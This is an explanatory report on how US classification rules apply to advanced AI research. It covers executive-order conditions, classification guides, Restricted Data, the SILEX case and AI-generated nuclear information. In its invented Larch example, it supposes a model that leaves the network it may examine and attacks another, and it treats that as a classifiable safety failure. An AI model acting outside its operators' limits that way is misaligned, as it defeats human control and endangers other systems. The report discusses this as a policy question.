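# Classification guidance for advanced AI research: how secrecy rules are set, applied and revised

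## What classification is, and why AI research fits it badly

Classification is the procedure a government uses to formally declare information secret because its disclosure could damage national security. Officials and contractors then follow classification guidance, written instructions on which facts about a subject they must protect, how strictly and for how long. In the United States, this system developed around weapons, intelligence and nuclear energy, where the government did the work itself or paid for it. But private companies do most of the leading research on artificial intelligence (AI). Before classification comes up, they face the practical question of who decides whether to publish when a researcher learns something important about an AI system or by using one.

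An AI company usually decides for itself whether to publish its findings. A case from December 2026 shows how this works when a finding is dangerous. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, announced that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems, according to WSVN's report *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, said in a joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They had reported them promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. Their statement does not mention an order to keep quiet. Only days before the NSA's announcement, according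 to WSVN, Anthropic had published a theoretical method against mathematical problems used in encryption, which it judged to be of no practical use to attackers for now. On the public record, then, Anthropic itself chose to disclose one finding and withhold the other, after talking to officials about the one it withheld.

### The vocabulary of classification

The rules now in force come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The regulation that implements them, *Classified National Security Information* (2010) in the Code of Federal Regulations, still rested on that order in July 2026. An official may classify information under the order only if four conditions all hold:

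- The official is an original classification authority, meaning someone with the power to decide for the first time that a piece of information is classified. The president and vice president have this power, as do agency heads and others whom the president designates, and they can delegate it in writing.
- The United States government owns the information, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it.
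- The information belongs to one of eight categories. These include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, scientific or technological matters "relating to the national security", and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.
- The official judges that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage also determines the classification level. Information is Confidential if its disclosure would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The order provides no scale for distinguishing these degrees of damage, so the official must use judgement. An official in significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one in doubt about the level must choose the lower. Under the Code of Federal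 Regulations, the official doesn't have to write down the expected damage when classifying the information, but must be able to do so later if someone challenges the decision.

Few people make such decisions. Far more people do derivative classification, in which they mark new material as classified because it repeats or restates information that someone has already ruled classified. For example, an analyst who summarises a Secret report in a memo marks the relevant part of the memo Secret, and doesn't need original classification authority to do so. If there is no earlier document to copy the marking from, the analyst checks a classification guide, which lists items of information about a subject with the level, reason and duration of secrecy for each.

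Controlled unclassified information is material that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. It is not a fourth, lower level of classification, and agencies protect it without any finding that disclosure would damage national security.

### Three sources of secrecy

Obama's order binds the executive branch and applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Congress can go further by statute. It established Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and again in the 1954 Act that replaced it. This is a class of nuclear information that is secret as soon as it is created, whoever produces it, without an official having to rule on it first. Congress has passed nothing comparable for AI.

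The remaining source of secrecy is a company's own confidentiality, which is the one that applies to AI research every day. Some of it is ordinary commercial secrecy, and some has a protective purpose much like the state's. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), for example, the company privately reports flaws it finds in other people's software and usually makes them public only after the vendor or maintainer agrees. As far as the joint statement shows, the cryptographic findings of 2026 are also secret in this way, though anything NSA staff have written about them is government information and could be classified.

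Company secrecy can be as restrictive as government classification. Under the Obama administration's order, no information may stay classified indefinitely, and officials may not classify anything to hide a violation of law, spare an organisation embarrassment or restrain competition. People with authorised access who think a classification improper can challenge it and appeal to a panel outside their own agency. A company's internal rule need not have any of these limits, but the company can drop the rule whenever it likes, while an official handling Secret material cannot.

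### From the Manhattan Project to private laboratories

Secrecy about nuclear research began with the researchers. In early 1939 physicists realised that splitting uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb, and Leo Szilard, an émigré at Columbia University, started urging colleagues to withhold results that could help Nazi Germany. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* recounts that the first attempts failed, partly because the leading French group did not go along. The government's uranium committee did not want to impose controls either. An admiral at its April 1940 meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves, and they did so from June 1940, when a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit began reviewing papers on fission before publication. Papers it held back would later be printed under their original dates so that the authors kept credit. One paper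 that scientists withheld in this period reported that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

The state's system had a separate origin. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first presidential classification order in March 1940, relying on a statute about the security of military installations and equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. The Manhattan Project, the Army's programme to build the atomic bomb, then turned military secrecy into a system for managing science. According to Quist, this was the first time rigorous controls covered large numbers of people who worked for private corporations and universities. Each person received only the information their own task required. Civilian science administrators had adopted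 that rule before the Army did, to convince the armed forces that academics could keep a secret. Several of the project's techniques later became standard in government security programmes. Congress kept the tight controls when it put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, and a presidential order of 1951 extended the power to classify to agencies outside the military.

Private firms took part in all of this as contractors. The government paid for the work, directed it, decided who could see the results and was the only customer for the bomb. Frontier AI has developed differently. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described a shift in the field that had taken place "mostly outside of Government", with much of the expertise concentrated in the private sector. The companies sell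 their models to the public, and the government is one buyer among many and sometimes buys late. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Donald Trump told agencies to buy faster to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. He also told them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier could disable or degrade a system on which American forces depend. Much of the science is also public. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, in 2017.

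The ownership condition is the most obvious obstacle to applying the 2009 rules to AI research. An original classification authority may be convinced that disclosing a company's result would do grave damage and still lack the power to classify it, because the government does not own or control the result and did not produce or commission it.

Even where the government does have a stake, the order bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, and that distinction is hard to apply to AI. Congress tried to draw a similar line for nuclear physics. The first draft of the 1946 Act left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information", but according to Quist the drafters found the two hard to separate, and the final Act controlled nearly everything. In AI the separation looks harder still. The same paper on training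 neural networks more efficiently is basic research to a university group, a way to save money to a company and a military advantage to a defence ministry. Controlling the whole nuclear field was at least feasible when it was a few years old and most of the people who understood it already worked for the government.

Classifying a line of AI research could also shut out some of the people doing it. The United States normally grants security clearances only to its own citizens, and the Biden administration credited the strength of the American AI industry in substantial part to scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs who had moved there from abroad.

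### What there is to keep secret

Even if an official had the authority to classify AI research, they would still have to decide exactly what to protect, and there are several quite different candidates.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. An agency might want to keep a test result about such a model secret, for example that it can break into a certain kind of military network. If NSA staff run the test, the government has produced the result and the order easily covers it. But the developer's staff may learn the same fact by running the test on their own machines, and then the ownership condition is again an obstacle to classifying it.

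Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the file containing them and has suitable computers can run the model. A developer can protect this file roughly as it would any valuable file, by limiting who can reach it and watching for large transfers. The Biden administration counted weights among what it called critical technical artifacts, meaning information that would substantially lower the cost of recreating or using a model's capabilities for someone other than its developer. Some developers choose not to protect their weights and release them for anyone to download.

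An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems, such as a way to train a model to the same standard with half the computing power. It is much harder to keep secret than a file, because a researcher can remember it after changing employers and explain it in conversation. A rival may also work it out independently, as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

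Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, and neither the Biden memorandum nor NSPM-11 defines it, so an official would struggle to classify "facts about AGI" as a category. A specific plan is easier to define, such as how the armed forces would respond if a laboratory credibly claimed to have built AGI, or a laboratory's own schedule for building it. The military plan is a familiar kind of government information, but the schedule belongs to a company.

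Biden's memorandum, which supplies several of these distinctions, is no longer in force. He signed it on 24 October 2024. Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded and replaced the memorandum and its associated guidance, on 5 June 2026, the date given in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Even while it was in force, Biden's memorandum dealt with the secrets of private laboratories mostly indirectly. For example, it directed the committee that screens foreign investment to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to a company's training techniques or algorithmic improvements.

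Trump's replacement, NSPM-11, relies on cooperation, directing defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The government may share intelligence about threats with these companies, help vet their staff and help them resist distillation attacks, in which an outsider trains a copy of a model on the original's answers. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so the public text may not be the whole policy. NSPM-11 does not keep Biden's definitions. It uses the term "frontier models" without defining it and omits "critical technical artifacts", the category that had covered model weights.

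## How a classification guide is written

Anyone drafting a classification guide first has to check that the Obama administration's order is still in force, because a later president can replace it by signing another. The Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives, which supervises classification across the government, cited it as the governing order in a notice of 30 March (ISOO, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published on 18 September, still treated it as the source of the rules.

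### Who decides, and on what grounds

The order limits who can delegate the power to classify. Only the president, the vice president, an agency head or another official designated by the president can delegate it for Top Secret information. An agency's senior security official can delegate it for Secret and Confidential information, but only after receiving Top Secret authority from the agency head. Everyone who holds the power must take yearly training, which covers how to avoid over-classification, and the agency suspends the authority of anyone who misses it.

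The first person to see a sensitive fact often lacks the authority to classify it. An employee, contractor or grant-holder who produces something they think should be secret must protect it as if it were, and send it to the agency responsible for the subject. That agency has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

The official then checks the other conditions. The government must own or control the information, which is rarely a difficulty inside a government programme. The information must also fall into one of the order's eight categories. These are military plans; intelligence, including cryptology; scientific, technological and economic matters; the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems; information from foreign governments; foreign relations; government programmes for safeguarding nuclear materials; and weapons of mass destruction.

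The categories exclude little, because most work on a government's own frontier model could count as a technological matter relating to national security. Whether that work is classified therefore depends almost entirely on the damage test. The order defines national security as the national defence or foreign relations of the United States. Lauren Harper, in her article for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls the phrase "damage to the national security" vague and wants Congress to set up a task force to define it strictly.

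The Department of Defense manual *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) defines the three levels somewhat more fully. Disclosure does Confidential-level damage if it leaves an organisation unable to perform one or more of its primary functions, Secret-level damage if the organisation loses a significant proportion of those functions, and Top Secret-level damage if the loss is catastrophic. In the manual's examples, compromising "significant" scientific or technological developments relating to national security points to Secret, while releasing state-of-the-art developments "vital to national security" points to Top Secret. In frontier AI nearly every new result is state of the art, so the official has to decide whether it is vital, and the manual has no test for that.

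The official must also set an end date. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they first look for a date or event within the next ten years after which the information will no longer be sensitive. If they cannot find one, they ordinarily choose ten years, and if that is too short, they may choose up to 25. Only information that would reveal a human intelligence source or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can be given a longer initial period, of up to 75 years. The duration does not depend on the classification level, so a Top Secret plan for next month's operation may need protection for a few weeks, while a Confidential fact may need it for a decade.

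Throughout the process, an official in significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified. However, the order states that this rule creates no rights subject to judicial review, so a scientist who thinks an official ignored a doubt cannot rely on it in court. The order also bans classifying basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security", but it weakens the ban by not defining basic research. The word "clearly" ought to favour openness, since a connection that takes a long argument to establish is not a clear one. Other provisions favour secrecy. For example, a leak does not automatically declassify information, and officials must presume that unauthorised disclosure of a foreign government's confidential information would do damage.

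### Facts that become secret together

Unclassified facts can reveal a secret when they are combined. Suppose a military base buys 20,000 AI processors, an electricity contract gives the date they will start running, and a job advertisement seeks people who know the software of one type of air-defence radar. Each fact may be harmless on its own, but together they could reveal that the armed forces are training a model to attack that radar, and roughly when it will be ready.

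The order calls this compilation. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that the individual items do not, and if that association or relationship meets the ordinary standards for classification. In the radar example, the connection between the purchases and the target is classified, while the price of the processors remains unclassified. Compilation can also raise the classification level, as when several Confidential facts together reveal something Secret.

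Officials could easily abuse this rule, since almost any large file is more useful to an adversary than a single page. The Department of Defense therefore tells them not to classify a collection merely because it contains a lot of information. They must be able to identify the new fact that the collection reveals and the damage that disclosing it would do. The guide should list the combinations its writers can foresee. Staff who notice one the guide does not cover must refer it to an original classification authority, because deciding that a newly revealed fact is secret is an original classification decision.

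AI makes it easier to find harmless facts that are revealing when combined. Someone who once needed weeks to connect procurement notices with job advertisements can now ask a model to do it. The Pentagon's manual has drafters consider whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence", but it does not explain what to do if it is. Drafters could classify more of the individual facts, but that would undo the distinction between a harmless item and a revealing collection.

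### Drafting, approval and distribution

The manual divides the writing of a guide into 13 steps. The drafter first checks that the information is eligible for classification. They then search an index of existing guides at the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's library for technical documents, to see whether another office has already ruled on the same facts. If two offices classify similar information at different levels, both must address the difference in their guides.

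The longest step is an analysis of what gives the United States an advantage. The drafter first establishes what researchers have published, what they know but have not published, and how much foreign countries know about the unpublished work. The drafter then considers questions such as how long a technical lead will last, which details would help a rival catch up sooner, and whether classification can protect those details. For an AI project, the drafter needs to follow the open literature closely, or they could classify a technique that a university group posted online six months earlier.

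The drafter chooses individual items only after this analysis, and assigns each a reason, a level and a duration. The drafter also identifies controlled unclassified information, consults the people who will use the guide, and checks the draft against guides from other parts of the department.

Each item gets its own row in a table, with columns for the item, its level, the reason, the declassification date, any limits on who may receive it, any category of controlled unclassified information, and remarks. Under every classified row, the drafter adds three short statements: why the information needs protection ("Value"), what disclosure would do ("Damage"), and how staff can talk about the subject openly, if they can ("Unclassified"). The drafter may not use ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret" or the phrase "at a minimum". If an item can be Secret in one circumstance and unclassified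 in another, the drafter must write two rows and describe each circumstance.

An original classification authority must approve the guide personally and in writing. This person must either be responsible for the programme or be the agency's senior security official, and must hold authority at the highest classification level in the guide. If even one row is Top Secret, an official whose authority stops at Secret cannot approve the guide.

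The office that wrote the guide sends it to the organisations that will use it. It also deposits a copy with the Defense Technical Information Center, unless the guide contains Top Secret or specially restricted material or is too sensitive for automatic distribution. In those cases, the office must still file a form so that the guide appears in the index. The public does not see these guides, even unclassified ones, because an adversary may learn where to look from a list of what an agency protects.

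When a decision cannot wait, an official can issue interim guidance in a memorandum that uses the same table, but must move it into a proper guide within a year. AI projects may need this often, since a new model can turn out to have an ability that nobody had listed. Otherwise, a guide can go up to five years without review.

### Six rows for an invented project

Suppose the Department of Defense is building an AI model called Larch to find weaknesses in its own networks before an enemy does. An official signs the project's classification guide on 1 December 2026. The project, the dates and the decisions in the table below are invented, and another official could defend different decisions.

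| Item of information | Level | Reason | Declassify on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that the department is training a model to find weaknesses in its networks | Unclassified | None | Not applicable |
| The computing budget for any single training run | Confidential | Technological matters | 1 December 2029 |
| The project's own changes to published training methods, where they make the model better at breaking into networks | Secret | Technological matters | 1 December 2031 |
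| The weights of any version the project has trained | Top Secret | Capabilities of systems | 1 December 2036 |
| The share of replica military networks the model breaks into during tests | Secret | Vulnerabilities of systems | When the department retires the networks it copied, or 1 December 2034, whichever comes first |
| Any uncorrected failure that lets the model act outside its operators' limits | Secret | Vulnerabilities of systems | When a corrected version passes the test that exposed the failure, or 1 December 2028, whichever comes first |

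The fact that the government is interested in a subject can be worth protecting, because it may prompt a rival to start similar work. But the department also has to hire people, sign contracts and ask Congress for money, all of which is harder if nobody may mention the project. Foreign governments probably already assume that the Pentagon does this kind of work. It is therefore doubtful that disclosure would cause damage, so the official leaves the project's existence unclassified.

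An outside expert might use the computing budget for a training run to estimate how capable the model is. It is hard to judge whether that estimate would be accurate enough to cause damage, and whether the expert could make it anyway from electricity use and public purchase records. Past practice suggests that officials will lean towards secrecy. Under the manual, resource information in intelligence work should generally be unclassified unless it reveals something about the mission and would jeopardise a particular function. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Manual Urges Precision in Classifying Information* found much the same rule in the 2013 edition and pointed out that the Pentagon nevertheless kept the budget of each of its intelligence agencies secret by default.

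**Training method.** The project's researchers will mostly use published techniques, which the guide does not classify. It is harder to decide whether to classify their own changes. A change that makes the model better at attacking networks may also make any model better at writing software, and a university would call it basic research. The official can classify basic research only if its connection to national security is clear, and has to decide whether this change qualifies. The five-year term is also a guess about how long it will take someone else to find the same change.

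The official classifies Larch's weights as Top Secret because anyone who copies them gets the whole working model. However, if the project started from a model that anyone can download, the original weights cannot become secret just because the Pentagon uses them. The manual has an equivalent rule for hardware, under which an unmodified commercial product stays unclassified even inside a classified system. Larch's answers are harder to classify. Derivative classification includes "generating in new form" information that is already classified, so an answer that exposes a secret weakness needs protection, while one that corrects a spelling mistake does not, even though the same weights produced both. Larch's guide would need more rows to cover different kinds of answers, or staff might treat all of them as Top Secret.

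**Cyber test score.** Drafters have to consider whether to make a system's performance known "as a show of force" or hide it to protect its weaknesses. Publishing a high score might deter an enemy by showing how well the department can find and repair its own weaknesses, but it would also show that the department's networks are easy to break into. The official chooses secrecy because the replicas resemble networks still in use, so the protection ends early if the department retires those networks.

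**Safety failure.** Suppose that in one test Larch leaves the network it has permission to examine and attacks another. An enemy who knew how to trigger this could turn the model against its owners, which is a sound reason for secrecy until the project fixes the flaw. But commercial models trained in similar ways may have the same flaw, and their developers won't know to look for it unless someone tells them. The failure would also embarrass the project, but the order does not allow secrecy for that reason. An official could have both reasons for classifying the failure, and an outsider would struggle to tell which one decided the matter. The short term and the early end date limit the harm if the official gets it wrong. Even after declassification, the department must review the information separately before releasing it to the public.

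If this last row described exactly how Larch escapes, it would reveal the failure to everyone who read the guide, so the drafter describes only the type of failure and leaves the details in a classified report.

### How staff use a row, and what a vague one does

Suppose Larch breaks into 14 of 40 replica networks, and an analyst has to brief a general on the result. The analyst marks the first paragraph of the briefing, which covers the project's existence, Unclassified. The second paragraph gives the score, so the analyst finds the matching row in the guide and marks the paragraph Secret. The analyst then copies the declassification instruction onto the document and adds the guide's name and their own. The official who signed the guide, not the analyst, decided that the score is sensitive.

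The official has written three statements under the row. The score is valuable because it shows which network designs need repair first. Disclosing it would do damage by showing an enemy how exposed the current designs are. In unclassified settings, staff may say that the department tests the model on copies of its networks, but may not give results. The analyst can use that last statement in a job advertisement, for example, without having to guess what is safe to mention.

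If a colleague later combines the score with a fact from another document that stays Secret until 2040, the whole new document must carry the 2040 date. Secrecy therefore tends to lengthen as staff combine material, even when nobody has decided that any of it needs to stay secret longer.

Suppose the row had read "Performance of the model: Secret". To follow the guide correctly, the analyst would have to apply that rule to the break-in score, Larch's response time and its result on a public mathematics test, even though no official had considered whether disclosing the response time would damage national security. An engineer who copied the response time into a request for faster computers would also have to mark that part of the request Secret, and a purchasing office without clearances could no longer handle it.

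Neither can remove the marking on their own authority. They can challenge it, and the agency should reply in writing within 60 days or say when it will. But the information stays classified in the meantime, and most people with a purchase to make will probably leave the marking alone. Vagueness can also cause the opposite error. If the row had said only "Sensitive results: Secret", one analyst might have decided that the break-in score was routine and left it unprotected.

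One badly worded row can affect hundreds of documents before anyone reviews it, because derivative decisions far outnumber original ones. Agencies made 58,501 original classification decisions in the 2017 fiscal year and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original decision, according to figures from the oversight office that the Knight First Amendment Institute cites. The ratio is only approximate, because many of the derivative decisions must have applied rulings from earlier years, and agencies' data were so poor that the office has published no government-wide count since then.

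### AI as a tool for handling secrets

Officials also have to decide whether staff may use AI on documents that are already secret, which is a separate question from whether a discovery about AI should be classified. The March 2026 ISOO notice on the use of AI prohibits agency staff from entering classified or controlled unclassified information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control or to any other environment without the necessary approval. An analyst on the Larch project, for example, could not paste the Secret paragraph into a public chatbot to improve its style.

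The notice also describes several types of AI system, because the risk depends on where information goes after a user enters it. An open system may learn from what its users type, while a closed one changes after deployment only if its developers or administrators change it. A one-way system takes in outside information but keeps what users enter within a set boundary. Agencies should have their security, technology and classification staff examine a system together before they allow secrets on it. The notice contains no guidance on whether model weights, training methods or test results should be classified, so it would not help the official who signed the Larch guide.

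The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, also wants AI to help with classification marking. ExecutiveGov's article *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes a memorandum of 5 October 2026 in which Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered a trial of AI-aided classification tools developed by the Air Force. The first limited version is due within 180 days. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single digital reference for original classification decisions. In an August request to industry, the Air Force said outdated programs contributed to high error rates and frequent over-classification.

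Such a tool could find the right row faster than an analyst searching through several guides, and it might detect when two guides conflict. But its markings would still depend on what officials had written in the guides. If a row said "Performance of the model: Secret", the tool could mark Larch's response time Secret in every document that mentions it.

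## When research in a private laboratory can be classified

The official who signed the invented Larch guide could classify the project's results because the Department of Defense was paying for the work. To classify a company's own discovery, an official must first find a similar connection to the government, because the Obama administration's order covers only information that the government owns, controls, produced itself or had someone else produce. Any one of these is enough, so the government does not have to own a result it commissioned.

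The condition applies to each piece of information, not to a company or a building. An engineer can work on both a classified contract and a commercial product, and different rules will apply to what they learn from each.

### Four cases under the executive order

Suppose the Air Force pays an AI company to train a model that plans aerial refuelling. The company produces the results for the government, so an original classification authority can classify them even if the company keeps the patents under the contract. The contract specifies which classification guidance the company must follow, and the company's cleared staff then mark documents much as government officials would.

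The boundary between the government's project and the company's own work is harder to draw. If the company invented its training method two years earlier with its own money, the Air Force doesn't gain control of the method by buying a model trained with it. But if engineers improve the method during the contract, they have arguably produced the improvement for the government, and the company will still want to use it in its commercial models. The parties need to settle this before the work starts. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes proposed contract terms that would let the government use the AI tools it buys for any lawful purpose, but even a licence that broad would not settle the matter, because it would not let the government decide who else may learn how the tools work.

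An intelligence agency might install a commercial model on a classified network. The weights that the company sells to everyone stay unclassified, like any other unmodified commercial product. But if the agency trains the model further on classified reports, it can classify the new weights, because someone might extract parts of those reports from them.

The company's support staff may also learn things on the network. Suppose a cleared engineer notices that the model invents sources when it summarises long intelligence reports. The company may already know from ordinary customers that the model does this in long summaries, and information about the general fault belongs to the company. But a particular agency's reliance on a model with this fault is government information, which the agency could have a good reason to keep secret.

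Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, asked AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for evaluation up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results or say which companies took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework for these reviews was still not public on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

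The government can classify the results of tests its own staff run, but the company still owns the weights. If officials hold a copy of the weights for a month on the company's terms, they probably don't control it in the sense the order requires. "Control" is the vaguest word in the condition, though, and a government lawyer could argue for a broader reading.

When officials share a classified result with a developer so that it can fix a flaw, the staff who receive the result need clearances and must protect it, but their colleagues may find the same flaw independently. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, quotes a rule for this from Jimmy Carter's 1978 classification order. Officials could not classify the product of non-government research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, unless the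 product incorporated or revealed classified information that the developer had already received. The Obama administration's order does not repeat this rule, though its ownership condition leads to much the same result. A developer that accepts a classified briefing may therefore struggle to prove that a finding it wants to publish came from its own work. Dated records of the tests it ran before the briefing would help.

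The government can also withhold evaluation results without classifying them. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in November that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had stopped publishing its research, but did not attribute this to classification. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but points out that the government has long published the thresholds in its export rules while keeping its assessment methods secret.

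Suppose a company uses its own money and computers, and no classified material, to discover how to train a frontier model at a tenth of the usual cost. The discovery has none of the connections to the government that the order requires, so officials cannot classify it under the order. They can buy the rights to it, offer the company a contract that covers later work, or ask the company to keep quiet. The Commerce Department can use export controls to restrict foreign access to a model, as it did with an Anthropic model in June 2026, but this does not classify the underlying research. To compel secrecy about the discovery itself, officials would need a power from Congress. Congress has given them two that do not depend on government ownership, one covering nuclear information and the other patent applications.

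### How Restricted Data reaches private work

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data by its subject, regardless of who owns it. The term covers information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. A physicist working alone can therefore create Restricted Data and, as Quist observes, have no right to possess it without a clearance. The Act does not forbid creating the information, but it forbids passing it to anyone without authorisation.

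Under the Department of Energy's current regulation, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information can be classified only if it falls within the statutory definition and its release would pose an undue risk to "the common defense and security". This process seems less automatic than the common labels for such information, "born classified" and "born secret", suggest. The department's director of classification considers criteria such as whether informed observers already know the fact, whether it would help a country or a terrorist group make a weapon, and whether publication would benefit public discussion or economic growth. The director starts by presuming that basic science is unclassified and that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data. If there is significant doubt, the information is not classified, as under the executive order.

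As a further safeguard, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify private information, and must do so personally and in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, though it may leave out all details of what it has classified.

This requirement is hard to reconcile with the idea that nuclear information is secret from birth. Quist reads the Act as allowing officials to release Restricted Data but not to create it, so the secretary's signature would only recognise a status that the information had from the start. But under the regulation the department "may classify" private information, which suggests that the status begins with the signature. The difference would matter to an inventor who emailed a design to a colleague the day before the secretary signed. The Act's criminal penalties apply to people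 who intend to injure the United States, or have reason to believe that someone will use the information to do so. Many honest inventors would therefore escape punishment, but they still could not be sure in advance what they were free to share.

The system has also covered few private firms. When the Department of Energy issued the regulation, it described the number of private entities with access to Restricted Data as very small. They were mostly firms with special access permits and firms working on isotope separation. An equivalent AI law would cover a much larger population of model developers, cloud companies and university groups, most of which have never had a security officer from the department on site.

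### The private nuclear cases

The best-documented case is SILEX, a process that uses lasers to enrich uranium by separating the isotope that sustains a chain reaction from the rest. A cheaper way to do this is useful to power companies and to anyone trying to build a bomb in secret. On 26 June 2001, the secretary of energy determined that certain privately generated information about SILEX was Restricted Data. According to Quist, this was the first such decision under the rule requiring the secretary or deputy secretary to make these decisions personally.

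Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, once described SILEX as the only case in which the government had classified private information under the Atomic Energy Act. It published a correction after two officials told it of other cases. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then the Department of Energy's director of classification, knew of at least one, involving a technology similar to atomic vapor laser isotope separation, another way of enriching uranium with lasers. Bryan Siebert, a former director, recalled that the government had also treated some of the laser fusion technology of a private company, KMS Fusion, as classified in the early 1970s.

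These accounts don't contradict Quist, whose claim covers only decisions under a rule first issued in the 1990s. But they rely on the memories of two officials, one of whom was speaking "offhand", and nobody has published a full count. Other companies may have received a visit, agreed to stop and never mentioned it.

The government often got what it wanted by asking. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear work, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the mid-to-late 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and they did. In 1972 it issued a public notice instructing "any person" working on isotope separation to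 report when they had demonstrated a process, so that the commission could tell them what was classified.

The centrifuge companies had entered the field with access permits from the commission, so they already depended on it for information. A frontier AI laboratory may also want government contracts, help with security or permission to export, which could make an informal request hard to refuse. A small group that plans to release its model for anyone to download has much less to lose by refusing.

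### When an AI model produces nuclear information

The rules on Restricted Data already apply to AI in one respect, because a model might tell its users how to build a nuclear weapon. Zhang and Henderson conclude in *AI "Born Secret"?* that such an answer may well be secret from the moment the model generates it, and that the developer would probably be liable for communicating it even if the model had pieced it together from public sources. The Department of Energy's rules similarly allow officials to classify a combination of unclassified facts when together they reveal something secret.

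A model's answer might reproduce a design feature that weapons laboratories already know and protect. That feature is already Restricted Data, so the secretary would not need to make a new decision. But if a private company's model worked out an enrichment process that nobody had thought of, the case would resemble SILEX, and the regulation appears to require the secretary's written decision before anyone treats the process as classified.

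The developer may be unable to tell which kind it has, or whether the answer is correct, because its staff usually lack the clearances to check. Government experts with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on suspected secrets that they see in the open literature, because their comments could tell an adversary which claims are accurate. So if a user posts a model's alarming answer online, a weapons scientist can't simply write to the developer to confirm it. The developer and the department would need a secure way to discuss it.

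According to Zhang and Henderson, if a developer publicly releases a model's weights and users can extract nuclear secrets from them, the model itself might be born secret, or perhaps only the weights that hold the nuclear information. With a closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's service, filters might stop the secrets from getting out, and then only the outputs would be Restricted Data.

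The argument about outputs is more convincing. Knowledge in a neural network is usually spread over many weights that also do other work, so a developer would struggle to find and remove the secret ones. Treating the whole file as Restricted Data would prevent people from using the model for translation or medical research because of a few answers about weapons. It is also unclear whether a model contains a secret if it can derive it only by reasoning from ordinary physics. A talented physicist can do the same, and the Act does not treat the physicist as Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson raise a version of this problem themselves when they ask how the doctrine should treat systems that can do scientific research independently.

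Zhang and Henderson's discussion of intent implies that when a developer says publicly that its models might help someone make a nuclear weapon, it gives prosecutors evidence that it had reason to expect harm. A general warning about future models is weak evidence that the company had reason to expect harm from a particular answer to a particular user, but a cautious lawyer might still advise it to publish fewer warnings. Clear guidance on what to test and whom to tell would reduce the incentive to withhold warnings. Zhang and Henderson want the government to provide this guidance because smaller laboratories, unlike a few large ones, cannot rely on informal contacts in Washington.

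Zhang and Henderson also point out that federal nuclear law may override state laws on the same danger. This question could have arisen with SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for certain catastrophic harms, including some from nuclear weapons. California's governor vetoed it in 2024, so no court had to decide whether federal law overrode it. In Congress, the proposed ATOMIC Act would have the Department of Energy's national laboratories test whether advanced models can generate sensitive nuclear information. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the bill covers only companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI development over five years. That leaves out the smaller developers that Zhang and Henderson worry about.

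### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The other power that does not depend on government ownership comes from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. To obtain a patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for others to reproduce it, and the patent office eventually publishes the description. The Act lets the government stop that publication.

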